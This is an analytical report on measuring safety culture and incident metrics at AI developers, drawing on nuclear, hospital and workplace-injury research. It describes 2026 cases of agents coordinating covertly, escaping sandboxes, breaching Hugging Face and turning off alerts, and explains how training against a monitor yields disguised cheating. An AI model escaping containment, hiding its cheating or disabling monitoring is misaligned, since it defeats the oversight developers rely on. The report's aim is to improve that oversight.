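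To tell whether a rise in reported incidents reflects more reporting or more failures, a company needs a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. An AI developer could, for example, have auditors read a random sample of its agents' work each year and check whether staff had already reported the incidents the auditors find.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by staff | 60 | 120 |
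| Incidents found by auditors | 50 | 50 |
| Auditors' incidents that staff had also reported | 10 | 30 |
| Estimated share reported | 20% | 60% |
| Estimated total of incidents | 300 | 200 |

Dividing the number of staff reports by the estimated share of incidents that staff report gives an estimate of total incidents. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. In this example, reports doubled while incidents apparently fell by a third. The rise in reporting is clear, but incidents may not have fallen, because with samples of this size the total could be anywhere from about 180 to 540 in the first year and from 170 to 260 in the second. The method also assumes that auditors are no more likely to find incidents that staff reported than incidents they didn't. If staff and auditors both overlook the same well-hidden failures, the estimated totals are too low.

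Some simple checks can help show whether a rise in reports comes from more failures or from more willingness to report. When people become more willing to report, most of the extra reports should concern near misses and small mistakes that they used to keep to themselves. The number of incidents that nobody can hide, such as an outage or a complaint from another company, should stay about the same. If that number rises too, the company is probably having more failures. The company can also check how many reports come from the people who made the mistake, since they usually have the most to lose by reporting it.

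AI developers' incident counts are ambiguous in the same way. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The high count could reflect badly behaved models, diligent investigators, or both, so a developer that reported no incidents would not deserve more trust.

### The argument over OpenAI's culture

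David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (its rules for managing severe risks) and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He calls this trial and error, and argues that it "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He attributes the approach to the optimism of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence and expect to solve problems as they arise.

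He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wants new science to establish that models will behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

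One of his examples is the Hugging Face breach. Another, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), is a more recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, The Indian Express reports. According to Mint, the company also told reporters it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

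Periodic failures alone don't show that a culture is broken. If each launch has a 10% chance of leading to a serious failure, there is about a 72% chance that at least one of 12 launches will do so, however conscientious the staff are. Nuclear operators also learn from failures, as the NRC's study of precursors shows. Robinson's stronger point is that failures are becoming more harmful, so a method that was tolerable for weak models may not be for the next ones.

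OpenAI's pauses are better evidence about its culture than its statements are, because the company lost time and money by pausing. But most of the pauses it has described followed an incident, as we would expect from Robinson's account. The decision to hold back GPT‑6.1 Astra is stronger evidence in OpenAI's favour, since the company acted before release.

Current and former OpenAI employees disagree about iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI until 2024, now regrets helping to spread the idea. In comments collected by thezvi, he says a company should learn from experience what it can't learn otherwise, but objects to releasing products with known flaws when the only benefit is shipping sooner. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" calls iterative deployment a massive success, and says that if further scaling is too dangerous, the company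 will have learned this through the process.

Outside investigators could test their disagreement by recording, for every serious incident, whether staff knew about the underlying flaw before release and what they decided to do about it. If 8 of 10 serious incidents came from known flaws, that would support Robinson and Brundage. If 8 of 10 came from flaws that no reasonable test would have found, the problem would lie more in the science, which Robinson also considers inadequate. The investigators would need access to the company's internal records, because staff who feared blame might say that nobody knew.

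Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, accepts the core of Robinson's criticism. He agrees that AI has not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields, and says that practices that worked a year ago are no longer sufficient to prevent serious incidents. J. Nathan Matias (2026) vouches for Robinson's character and urges people to take notice when someone so pragmatic decides that he can't solve a problem from inside. Matias knows Robinson, so his praise makes it less likely that Robinson is acting out of spite, but it adds no separate evidence about OpenAI.

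The blogger thezvi thinks even the culture Robinson wants would not be good enough for AI systems much smarter than people. He rates Anthropic's culture well above OpenAI's, especially among technical staff, but says much of Anthropic doesn't share it and expects to muddle through. His judgement rests partly on conversations with employees, and readers can't tell how he chose them or what they said.

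### Resignations as an indicator

Jan Leike had made a similar complaint to Robinson's when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Gizmodo lists several later departures among the company's safety leaders and the closure of two safety teams. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

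These resignations resemble the allegations that nuclear workers send to the NRC, which tended to be more common at plants with less of a questioning attitude. But the NRC receives allegations from every site through the same channel, so it can compare totals across 63 sites. A list of prominent resignations isn't collected consistently across companies and doesn't show how many safety staff each one employs. OpenAI may lose more safety leaders simply because it employs more of them, or because rival companies offer them better jobs. Comparing the share of safety staff who leave each year with the share of other staff who leave the same company would be more informative, especially if an outsider interviewed everyone who left, including those who left quietly.

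Leike's warning came two years before the Hugging Face breach. The breach would be stronger evidence that the warning was a successful prediction if companies whose safety leaders had stayed were known to have had fewer serious incidents since. This can't be checked because nobody has published comparable incident rates for the major developers.

### What it would take to measure culture at an AI developer

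In their published comments, Robinson and his critics argue from incidents, company policies and personal experience. Neither side cites a staff survey or an indicator that anyone has tested against later failures. Robinson's experience deserves weight because he worked on the safety reports, but he would have seen only part of the company.

A developer could begin by hiring an independent organisation to run an anonymous survey every year, with the same questions about whether managers put safety before deadlines and whether staff feel able to object. The developer could publish the results by type of work. Morrow and colleagues say no established score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, so a single year's result would be hard to interpret. A fall in scores between years, or a large gap between managers' and engineers' answers, would give the board something specific to investigate.

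Testing whether the survey predicts failures would be much harder. With only six companies, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the correlations found in other industries are far weaker. Comparing teams within companies is more promising. Edmondson found that willingness to discuss mistakes varied between units of the same hospital, and AI teams may differ in the same way. But if the true correlation is −0.24, as in the studies that measured safety climate before injuries occurred, researchers would need about 130 teams for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also need an outcome common enough to vary between teams, such as unauthorised actions by the agents each team runs.

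The traces need testing as well. According to an older review on the NRC's website, researchers still had to identify reliable indicators of safety culture, and AI developers have studied the question for far less time than the nuclear industry. They could start with measures drawn from records they already hold, such as how long safety faults stay open and how often a launch goes ahead over a written objection. An auditor could also plant a worrying entry in the logs shortly before a launch, then see whether anyone reports it and whether the manager investigates. People who suspect a drill may behave better than usual, as AI models may when they suspect a test.

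## Steering a slow-changing organisation by a fast-changing metric

The rate at which a company's AI agents are flagged for unauthorised actions can change overnight, but the company's safety culture takes years to change. If the rate rises, managers can order a quick technical patch, such as a filter that blocks a particular command, and the rate may fall within a day. They can also reform the habits, staffing and priorities that let the fault through, for example by hiring enough safety staff to test each release properly. Hiring takes months, and it may take years before engineers treat the safety team's objections as a normal part of a launch. By then the patch has long since lowered the rate, and managers may no longer see why they need the reform.

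### How a patch can stall reform

An invented model shows how this could happen. A company's agents start with 10 failures a month. Each failure that managers see pushes the company to reform a little, so the underlying number falls each month by 1% for every visible failure:

next month's failures = this month's failures × (1 − 0.01 × visible failures)

If managers see all 10 failures in the first month, failures fall by 10% to 9, then by 9% to 8.19, and so on to about 4.4 a month after a year. If the company instead begins with a patch that blocks 80% of failures before they do damage, and nobody counts the blocked ones, managers see only 2 failures in the first month, so the underlying number falls by 2%. After a year it is still about 8.0 a month.

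| After one year | Underlying failures a month | Failures that get through | Failures that get through if a new model defeats the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Patch, reform driven by visible failures | 8.0 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Patch, blocked failures count too | 4.4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Patch, reform fixed at 5% a month | 5.4 | 1.1 | 5.4 |

The company with the patch looks much safer on a chart of visible failures, with 1.6 a month against 4.4 for the company without it. Then each company releases a new model that can get round the patch. If their habits produce as many underlying failures as before, visible failures rise from 1.6 to 8.0 a month at the company with the patch and stay at 4.4 at the other.

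The patch may still be worthwhile. In the first year, about 22 failures get through at the patched company and 80 at the other. In the second year, when the patch is useless, the figures are 68 and 43. Over both years, the patched company has 90 failures and the other has 123. The patch therefore reduces total harm unless the new model's failures are more than about 2.3 times as harmful as the old model's, which they could be if the new model is much more capable.

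The company can avoid this trade-off if reform doesn't depend on visible failures. If it counts blocked failures and reacts to them as strongly as to visible ones, the underlying number falls to 4.4 even with the patch. If the board commits to a programme that cuts failures by 5% a month whatever the chart shows, the number falls to 5.4 with or without the patch. Blocked failures are easy to count, since the filter can log them, but managers may find it hard to take 8 of them as seriously as 8 customer complaints.

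*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a related problem in manufacturing. Employees divide their time between producing things and improving how they produce them. When output falls short, managers can press people to work harder, and the quickest way to comply is to skip maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises at once, but equipment and skills later deteriorate, which lowers output again and leads managers to apply more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

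*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002) describes why managers don't notice the capability trap. If output rises after managers apply pressure, they conclude that people had been slacking and see no reason to look for a fault in the process. Repenning and Sterman based this account on two improvement efforts at a large American car maker, one that succeeded and one that largely failed. Their interviews and simulation can show that the explanation is coherent, but two cases are too few to show how common the trap is.

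Unlike the invented model, which depends on visibility, their mechanism depends on time. This matters for patches because engineers who no longer have to clean up after 8 of every 10 failures have more hours for prevention. A patch could therefore speed up reform, provided managers don't assign those hours to the next launch. An AI company could check this by comparing the hours its engineers spent on prevention before and after each major patch.

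### Reacting to noise

Managers can also overreact to a metric by treating random variation as a change in safety. Companies in many industries judge safety by the total recordable incident rate, which is the number of work injuries beyond first aid per 200,000 hours worked (roughly what 100 full-time workers work in a year). In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021), Matthew Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of data covering more than three trillion worker hours. They attributed 96–98% of the variation in the rate to chance and found no discernible association between the rate and deaths.

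A company with 500 workers logs about a million hours a year, so if its true injury rate is 2.0, it should expect 10 recordable injuries. If injuries occur independently, chance alone could easily produce any number from 4 to 17, giving a reported rate between 0.8 and 3.4. A manager could therefore earn a bonus one year and lose it the next without anyone working more or less safely.

A stable estimate of an injury rate takes far more working hours than most companies have. To measure a true rate of 1.0 injury per 200,000 hours to within 0.05, enough to justify reporting the first decimal place, a company needs about 1,540 injuries, because (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,540. That many injuries would take about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people. Justifying the second decimal place would take a hundred times as many hours.

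The share of variation due to chance depends on how much exposure each figure covers. The fall of a third in American private industry's injury rate since 2009 involved far too many injuries to be due to chance. In this respect, flag rates are often closer to the national figure than to the small company's. If an AI developer's flags fall from 800 to 400 in 100,000 independent sessions, the change is almost certainly more than chance. But flags may cluster, since a single customer's broken task can trigger hundreds of them. Confirmed serious incidents, which the developer's board cares about most, are also much rarer than flags, so the developer is most likely to mistake noise for a trend in those figures.

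A control chart helps to separate the two. Walter Shewhart developed it at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s for monitoring factory output. The chart shows each month's count around the long-run average, with limits that a stable process rarely crosses. For counts of independent events, the usual limits are three times the square root of the average on either side. If a developer averages 9 confirmed incidents a month, they are:

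9 ± 3 × √9 = 0 and 18

A month with 14 incidents is within the limits. Even if nothing has changed, there is about a 60% chance of at least one month that bad in a year. The next month then has about a 93% chance of fewer than 14 incidents, whatever managers do. If they hold an emergency meeting and issue new rules, they will probably see an improvement and credit the meeting for it.

A month with 19 incidents would be a signal, because a stable process averaging 9 incidents a month would exceed 18 only about once in 400 months. Eight consecutive months below the average would also be a signal, since a stable process has about a 1 in 540 chance of producing that in any given eight months. This second rule is needed because the lower limit is zero, so no single good month can show an improvement. If the developer halved its true rate to 4.5, the chance that the next eight months were all below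 9 would still be only 72%, so confirming even that large an improvement could take most of a year.

Adjusting a stable process after every result makes its results more variable. The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated this in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) with a funnel that drops marbles towards a target. If someone moves the funnel after each drop to compensate for the last miss, the variance of the landing points doubles. An AI developer would do something similar if it tightened its agents' permissions after every bad month and relaxed them after every good one.

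A control chart is for judging rates, though. If an agent breaks into another company's network, the developer should find out how, even if the total number of incidents that month is ordinary.

### Infection rates in intensive care

Some of the best evidence that fast feedback can work comes from hospitals in Michigan. Doctors in intensive care often put a catheter, a thin tube, into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the bloodstream along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes a programme in 103 intensive care units. Staff were to wash their hands, cover the patient with a full sterile drape, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that were no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit received regular reports of its own infection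 rate.

| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | Before | 16–18 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Average across units, Michigan | 7.7 | 1.4 |

The median unit went from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. Pronovost and colleagues (2010) followed up 90 of the units and found that the average was still only 1.1 after about three years. The improvement was more than a temporary response to extra attention, and it came partly from changes in who could object to whom.

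But the study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how far infections would have fallen anyway. Matching Michigan, an English programme, allowed a better test because groups of hospitals joined at different times. In *'Matching Michigan'*, Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) reported data from 215 intensive care units. The rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 infections per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months, but the decline did not speed up after units received the training. Bloodstream infections that patients already had when they arrived in intensive care, which the programme could hardly have prevented, fell in parallel. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend in English hospitals.

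The English result doesn't show that the Michigan programme failed. English hospitals were already under strong national pressure to reduce infections, and the practices that worked in Michigan were well known by then, so the training may have added little. A later comparison also found that deaths among older intensive-care patients fell more in Michigan than in surrounding states. Background trends may still account for some of Michigan's fall in infections.

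AI developers can copy the English check. Suppose a developer introduces a new rule about passwords, and misuse of passwords falls by half. The developer should also look at a kind of failure the rule could not affect, such as made-up citations. If those fell by half as well, the cause may be a new model or a change in customers' tasks.

Conditions in Michigan were also unusually favourable for steering by a metric. The metric measured the harm itself, which appeared within days, and researchers already knew which practices prevented it. The people who inserted the catheters also saw the rate. A developer could similarly send each engineering team a monthly count of its agents' unauthorised actions, but it would have much weaker evidence about how to reduce them.

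### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Agents in OpenAI's research environment had been using Artifactory, an internal service for installing software, as a message board. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents posting there and reaching the internet in late May 2026. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage. OpenAI's security team first responded by blocking a known route to higher privileges, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the service. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which removed a warning sign. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed.

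The leaders handling the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May, so they didn't understand that agents were cooperating without permission. The repair fixed the outage but not its cause. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave messages and were back on the internet, and a few days later they broke into Hugging Face. It's hard to say whether the responders would have studied the message board if it had survived, but they could learn little from it once it was gone.

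OpenAI had another warning that summer, when a long-running research model got around its restrictions and the company took it offline. According to thezvi, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post results on GitHub, where earlier models had given up. He praises the company for pausing the model but argues that to "patch the marginal issue over and over" causes trouble later, because smarter models will find holes that nobody has patched. OpenAI would probably answer that it also retrained the model and built new tests. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company saw no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored limited access, and that it then adjusted its cautious initial controls to interrupt less often. Fewer needless interruptions are an improvement, as long as the company tests whether the looser controls still stop the serious cases.

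The response to the Hugging Face breach was much broader. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It cited both the breach and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so the pause was partly a response to a forecast. It also introduced stronger isolation and a rule for responders. When a top-priority alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

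On 20 September, a model in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. If the alert was top priority, the August rule called for a pause within about 45 minutes of the breach. The company revised its response procedures afterwards.

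The flag itself came much faster than in earlier incidents.

| Incident | Began | OpenAI noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Agents regain internet access before the Hugging Face breach | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Model reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | 15 minutes |

This is an improvement in the case OpenAI caught, but the trend is probably weaker than it looks in the table, since September incidents that take longer to discover may be missing. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and that the monitor had not given all of them the expected severity. In some, reviewers saw that the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for and concluded that it had not got out at all.

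*OpenAI's September report*, as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), acknowledges that OpenAI assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company abandoned that model's training run, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October.

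During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of the training environment. It had cut many of the environment's outside connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining connections. According to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026), engineers fixed these weaknesses, and the number of new flaws dropped considerably as the search went on.

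That drop is another fast metric that needs careful reading. Suppose the agents find 40 flaws in the first week, 15 in the second and 3 in the third. There may be few flaws left, or few that these agents can find. OpenAI warns that more capable models could find others. To find out which is true, the company could give the repaired environment to a stronger model and see whether the count jumps back up.

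### Evidence of lasting change

In each incident, agents got out through a shared service that the sandbox had to use. In May and July it was a service for installing software, and in September one for looking up addresses. OpenAI's own agents later found weaknesses in other shared services, for logging and authentication. Closing one route left the others open. In October OpenAI went further than a patch and announced that it would train frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. This protects against routes that nobody has found yet, provided the separation holds.

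The rule is also easier to reverse than a change in habits. OpenAI says it will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it didn't say what those would be. If the company published the conditions now, outsiders could later check whether it lifted the rule because it had met them or because a competitor was ahead. Keeping the rule through a year without incidents, even though doing so somewhat harmed its products, would be better evidence of the company's priorities than a pause in the week after a breach.

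The amount of computing OpenAI devotes to monitoring could provide similar evidence. In August the company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. More efficient monitors could lower that figure without any loss of care, so OpenAI would need to explain a fall, perhaps by showing that it still catches the same share of staged misbehaviour. If it catches a smaller share and uses the freed computing for training, the precaution has weakened, even though the number of flags may look better.

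The May warning suggests a more direct measure, which is how long an odd observation takes to get from the employee who first sees it to someone who can stop the work. In that case, about six weeks passed and the information still hadn't reached the people who needed it. OpenAI's new reporting framework may help, but a new channel is only evidence of lasting change if people keep using it after the publicity fades. Each year, an auditor could trace a sample of incidents back to their earliest mention in internal messages and report the typical delay.

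The yearly share of serious incidents that come from known flaws would also be worth tracking, because it bears on Robinson's criticism. Suppose it fell from 6 of 10 in 2026 to 1 of 10 in 2028. That would suggest a real change, but by the usual test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. The evidence would be more convincing if most of the managers who ordered the 2026 pauses had left by then, because the habits would have outlasted the people who introduced them.

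## How metrics are gamed, and what limits the gaming

If a board paid managers to reduce the share of incidents that come from known flaws, the easiest way to earn the bonus would be to stop recording flaws. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly wrote that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort whatever it is meant to monitor.

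*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often treat as one: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism requires an agent whose aims differ from the overseer's.

### Picking the best score

The regressional mechanism is the simplest. A metric reflects partly true safety and partly error, so the highest score tends to be one that error has raised. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. Suppose also that the score and true safety both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6. On average, the released version's score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its true safety is only 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5, above.

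The developer has still chosen well, because a version picked at random would be average. But the developer would be wrong to tell the board that the model is 2.5 standard deviations safer than average. Retesting the winner on a second metric, just as good but with errors unrelated to the first's, would expose much of the exaggeration. The winner would score only 0.9 on average (0.6 × 1.5).

With errors like these, a longer search still finds a safer model. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. When large errors are common enough, pushing the metric further can become useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form).

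Suppose one version in 1,000 has a quirk that always gets it the top score on the metric, perhaps because it recognises the test, but its true safety is 2 standard deviations below average.

| Versions tested | Best score, ordinary errors | True safety of the winner, ordinary errors | True safety of the winner if 1 version in 1,000 fools the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
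| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | −2.0 |

In the last column, a developer who tests 100 versions gets a fairly safe model on average, while one who tests 1,000 gets a less safe model than random choice would give. This is the extremal mechanism, in which a relation that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. A developer who estimated the correlation from 50 versions would probably have seen no version with the quirk. The estimate of 0.6 could be accurate for nearly all versions and still not help predict how safe the highest-scoring one is.

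### Moving the metric without changing the behaviour

In the causal mechanism, the overseer's action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Suppose an agent's misbehaviour produces log entries, which a monitor reads and flags. If engineers shorten the logs to save storage, the number of flags falls but the misbehaviour continues. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the overseer understands how the metric relates to the goal.

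The adversarial mechanism involves people who know the metric and want something else. A team that would lose its launch date over a high flag rate might move its riskiest tests to an unmonitored machine. Sometimes the reward an overseer offers creates the problem. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. An AI company that paid its engineers for every sandbox flaw they reported would give them a reason to leave flaws in the sandbox.

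### Injuries that nobody reports

Workplace injury rates show how much a safety metric can miss when it relies on people who may be worse off if they report. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that 20% to 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses to managers or compensation programmes. The range is wide partly because the studies asked different questions. The lowest figure is for apprentice carpenters, who were asked about any injury in their careers, and the highest is for nursing-home workers with back pain, who were asked about compensation claims.

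Many workers left injuries unreported because they thought them minor, didn't know the procedure or found it too much trouble, so much of the underreporting isn't gaming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* adds that the definitions are complex and that some employers don't know the rules. But workers also feared the consequences of reporting, and some had money at stake. ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported* describes a study of 135 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, 27% of whom admitted leaving injuries unreported at some point. One reason was fear of losing rewards for limiting lost work time.

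The evidence on such rewards is mixed. Kyung and colleagues list them among the factors associated with more reporting in the study of apprentice carpenters, and list discipline for injured workers among those associated with less.

In 2008, Tahira Probst and two colleagues examined how under-reporting varied with a company's safety climate. Companies with a poor climate left 81% of eligible injuries unreported, compared with 47% at companies with a positive one, according to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*. At those rates, 19 of every 100 injuries are recorded in a poor climate and 53 in a positive one, so a company with a poor climate could have almost 2.8 times as many injuries and report the same rate.

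Later research supports the link but complicates it. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, each standard-deviation improvement in safety climate was associated with a 23% lower prevalence of under-reporting. Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, found that supervisors' enforcement of safety rules predicted under-reporting more consistently than the organisation's overall safety climate did. An AI company with a good average safety climate could still have a manager whose team reports almost nothing.

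Employers can also change which injuries are counted. Welch, Dong and colleagues report that lost-time injury rates at the largest American construction employers fell by as much as 92% between 1988 and 1999. But between 1990 and 2000, the rate of cases in which an injured worker stayed on with restricted duties rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. An employer that gives a worker with a bad back a desk job for a week has no lost-time injury to record. At least 14% of construction employers in Massachusetts also misclassified workers as independent contractors, whose injuries were left out of the count. Welch and colleagues think practices like these may explain some of the fall, though part of it could be a real drop in injuries.

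### Ambulances and waiting times in England

In the early 2000s, the British government gave each public health care organisation in England a star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results faced a greater risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) studied how managers responded.

From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only about 40%. Once it became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70% within a year. Inspectors then found that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, whereas in unaltered records the number of responses falls fairly smoothly as the times get longer.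 The services also classified their own calls, and the share they logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets.

| Target | How some hospitals met it |
|---|---|
| Deal with emergency patients within 4 hours | Kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
| The same target, during the measured period | Brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations |
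| Admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours | Moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds |
| See new eye patients promptly | Cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target |

Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision because the hospital delayed their eye appointments, and this count is probably an underestimate.

But the targets probably also did some good. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Waits in England's emergency departments may well have become shorter too, though not as short as the hospitals claimed. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours there, while 77% of patients in an independent survey said so, up from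 69% two years earlier. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

People can game a metric without falsifying anything. Sigerson and colleagues report an example from a participant at the 2026 workshop of online platforms. A team finds that users' activity at 7 days correlated with their activity at 60 days in past experiments, then sends a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day 7 because of the notification, but this is little reason to expect them to be active on day 60.

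### What an AI developer could do to its own chart

Suppose a developer recorded 24 serious incidents in 1.2 million sessions last quarter. This quarter, its agents behave the same way and do the same amount of work, but four record-keeping decisions change the reported incident rate.

| Decision (each adds to those above it) | Serious incidents counted | Sessions counted | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
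| No change | 24 | 1.2 million | 20 |
| Incidents that harm nobody outside the company become "moderate" | 16 | 1.2 million | 13 |
| Experimental projects leave the monitored group | 12 | 1.0 million | 12 |
| Each helper agent that an agent starts counts as a separate session | 12 | 2.0 million | 6 |
| Four cases are still "under review" when the report is due | 8 | 2.0 million | 4 |

The rate falls by 80%. Each of these decisions has a respectable reason, and different people might make them without discussing the chart. The board would have trouble proving that anyone had cheated, so it makes more sense to prevent such changes from affecting the trend than to look for culprits.

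Delays in classifying cases lower the reported rate only temporarily if the company later corrects its old figures, but the rate stays too low every quarter if it never does. Managers could also, in good faith, keep the most serious cases under review longest because those are the hardest to investigate.

### Training against a monitor

An AI model can game a metric without intending to deceive. If training penalizes the model whenever a monitor flags it, the model gets the same reward for misbehaving in ways the monitor misses as for misbehaving less.

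Suppose an agent earns one point for code that passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and the monitor never flags it. Cheating always passes, but the monitor flags open cheating 80% of the time and disguised cheating 10% of the time.

| Average points per task | No penalty | 1 point per flag | 5 points per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Open cheating | 1.0 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
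| Disguised cheating | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The agent gains nothing by disguising its cheating when there is no penalty, but disguised cheating earns the most points under either penalty. A penalty of more than six points would make honest work earn the most, but only until training produced a disguise that the monitor flagged less than 10% of the time.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, while a second model read its chain of thought and looked for cheating. Before its verdicts affected training, this monitor worked well, and better than one that saw only the model's actions. The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training reduced cheating, but with more of it the model kept cheating and its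 written reasoning no longer revealed it. A developer who looked only at how often the monitor flagged cheating would have thought the training was a success. The experiment covers one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of task, so it doesn't show how much of this training is safe elsewhere.

This result supports OpenAI's policy of keeping monitor flags out of a model's reward. Other parts of the reward can still penalise misbehaviour, as they did in the September run that OpenAI abandoned.

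The policy doesn't remove all the pressure, because flags still influence which runs continue. A developer that drops the versions with many flags and keeps the rest is selecting on the monitor's score, as in the example of the 100 versions. A few dozen such choices exert far less pressure than millions of graded samples. Still, a developer that reports a low flag rate should also report how many versions it tried, because readers should discount the lowest rate among 100 versions more than the lower of two.

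Models also exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than they used to, according to Bengio and colleagues. Agents sometimes interfere with monitoring itself. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes two internal coding tasks during which OpenAI found this happening.

### Random audits

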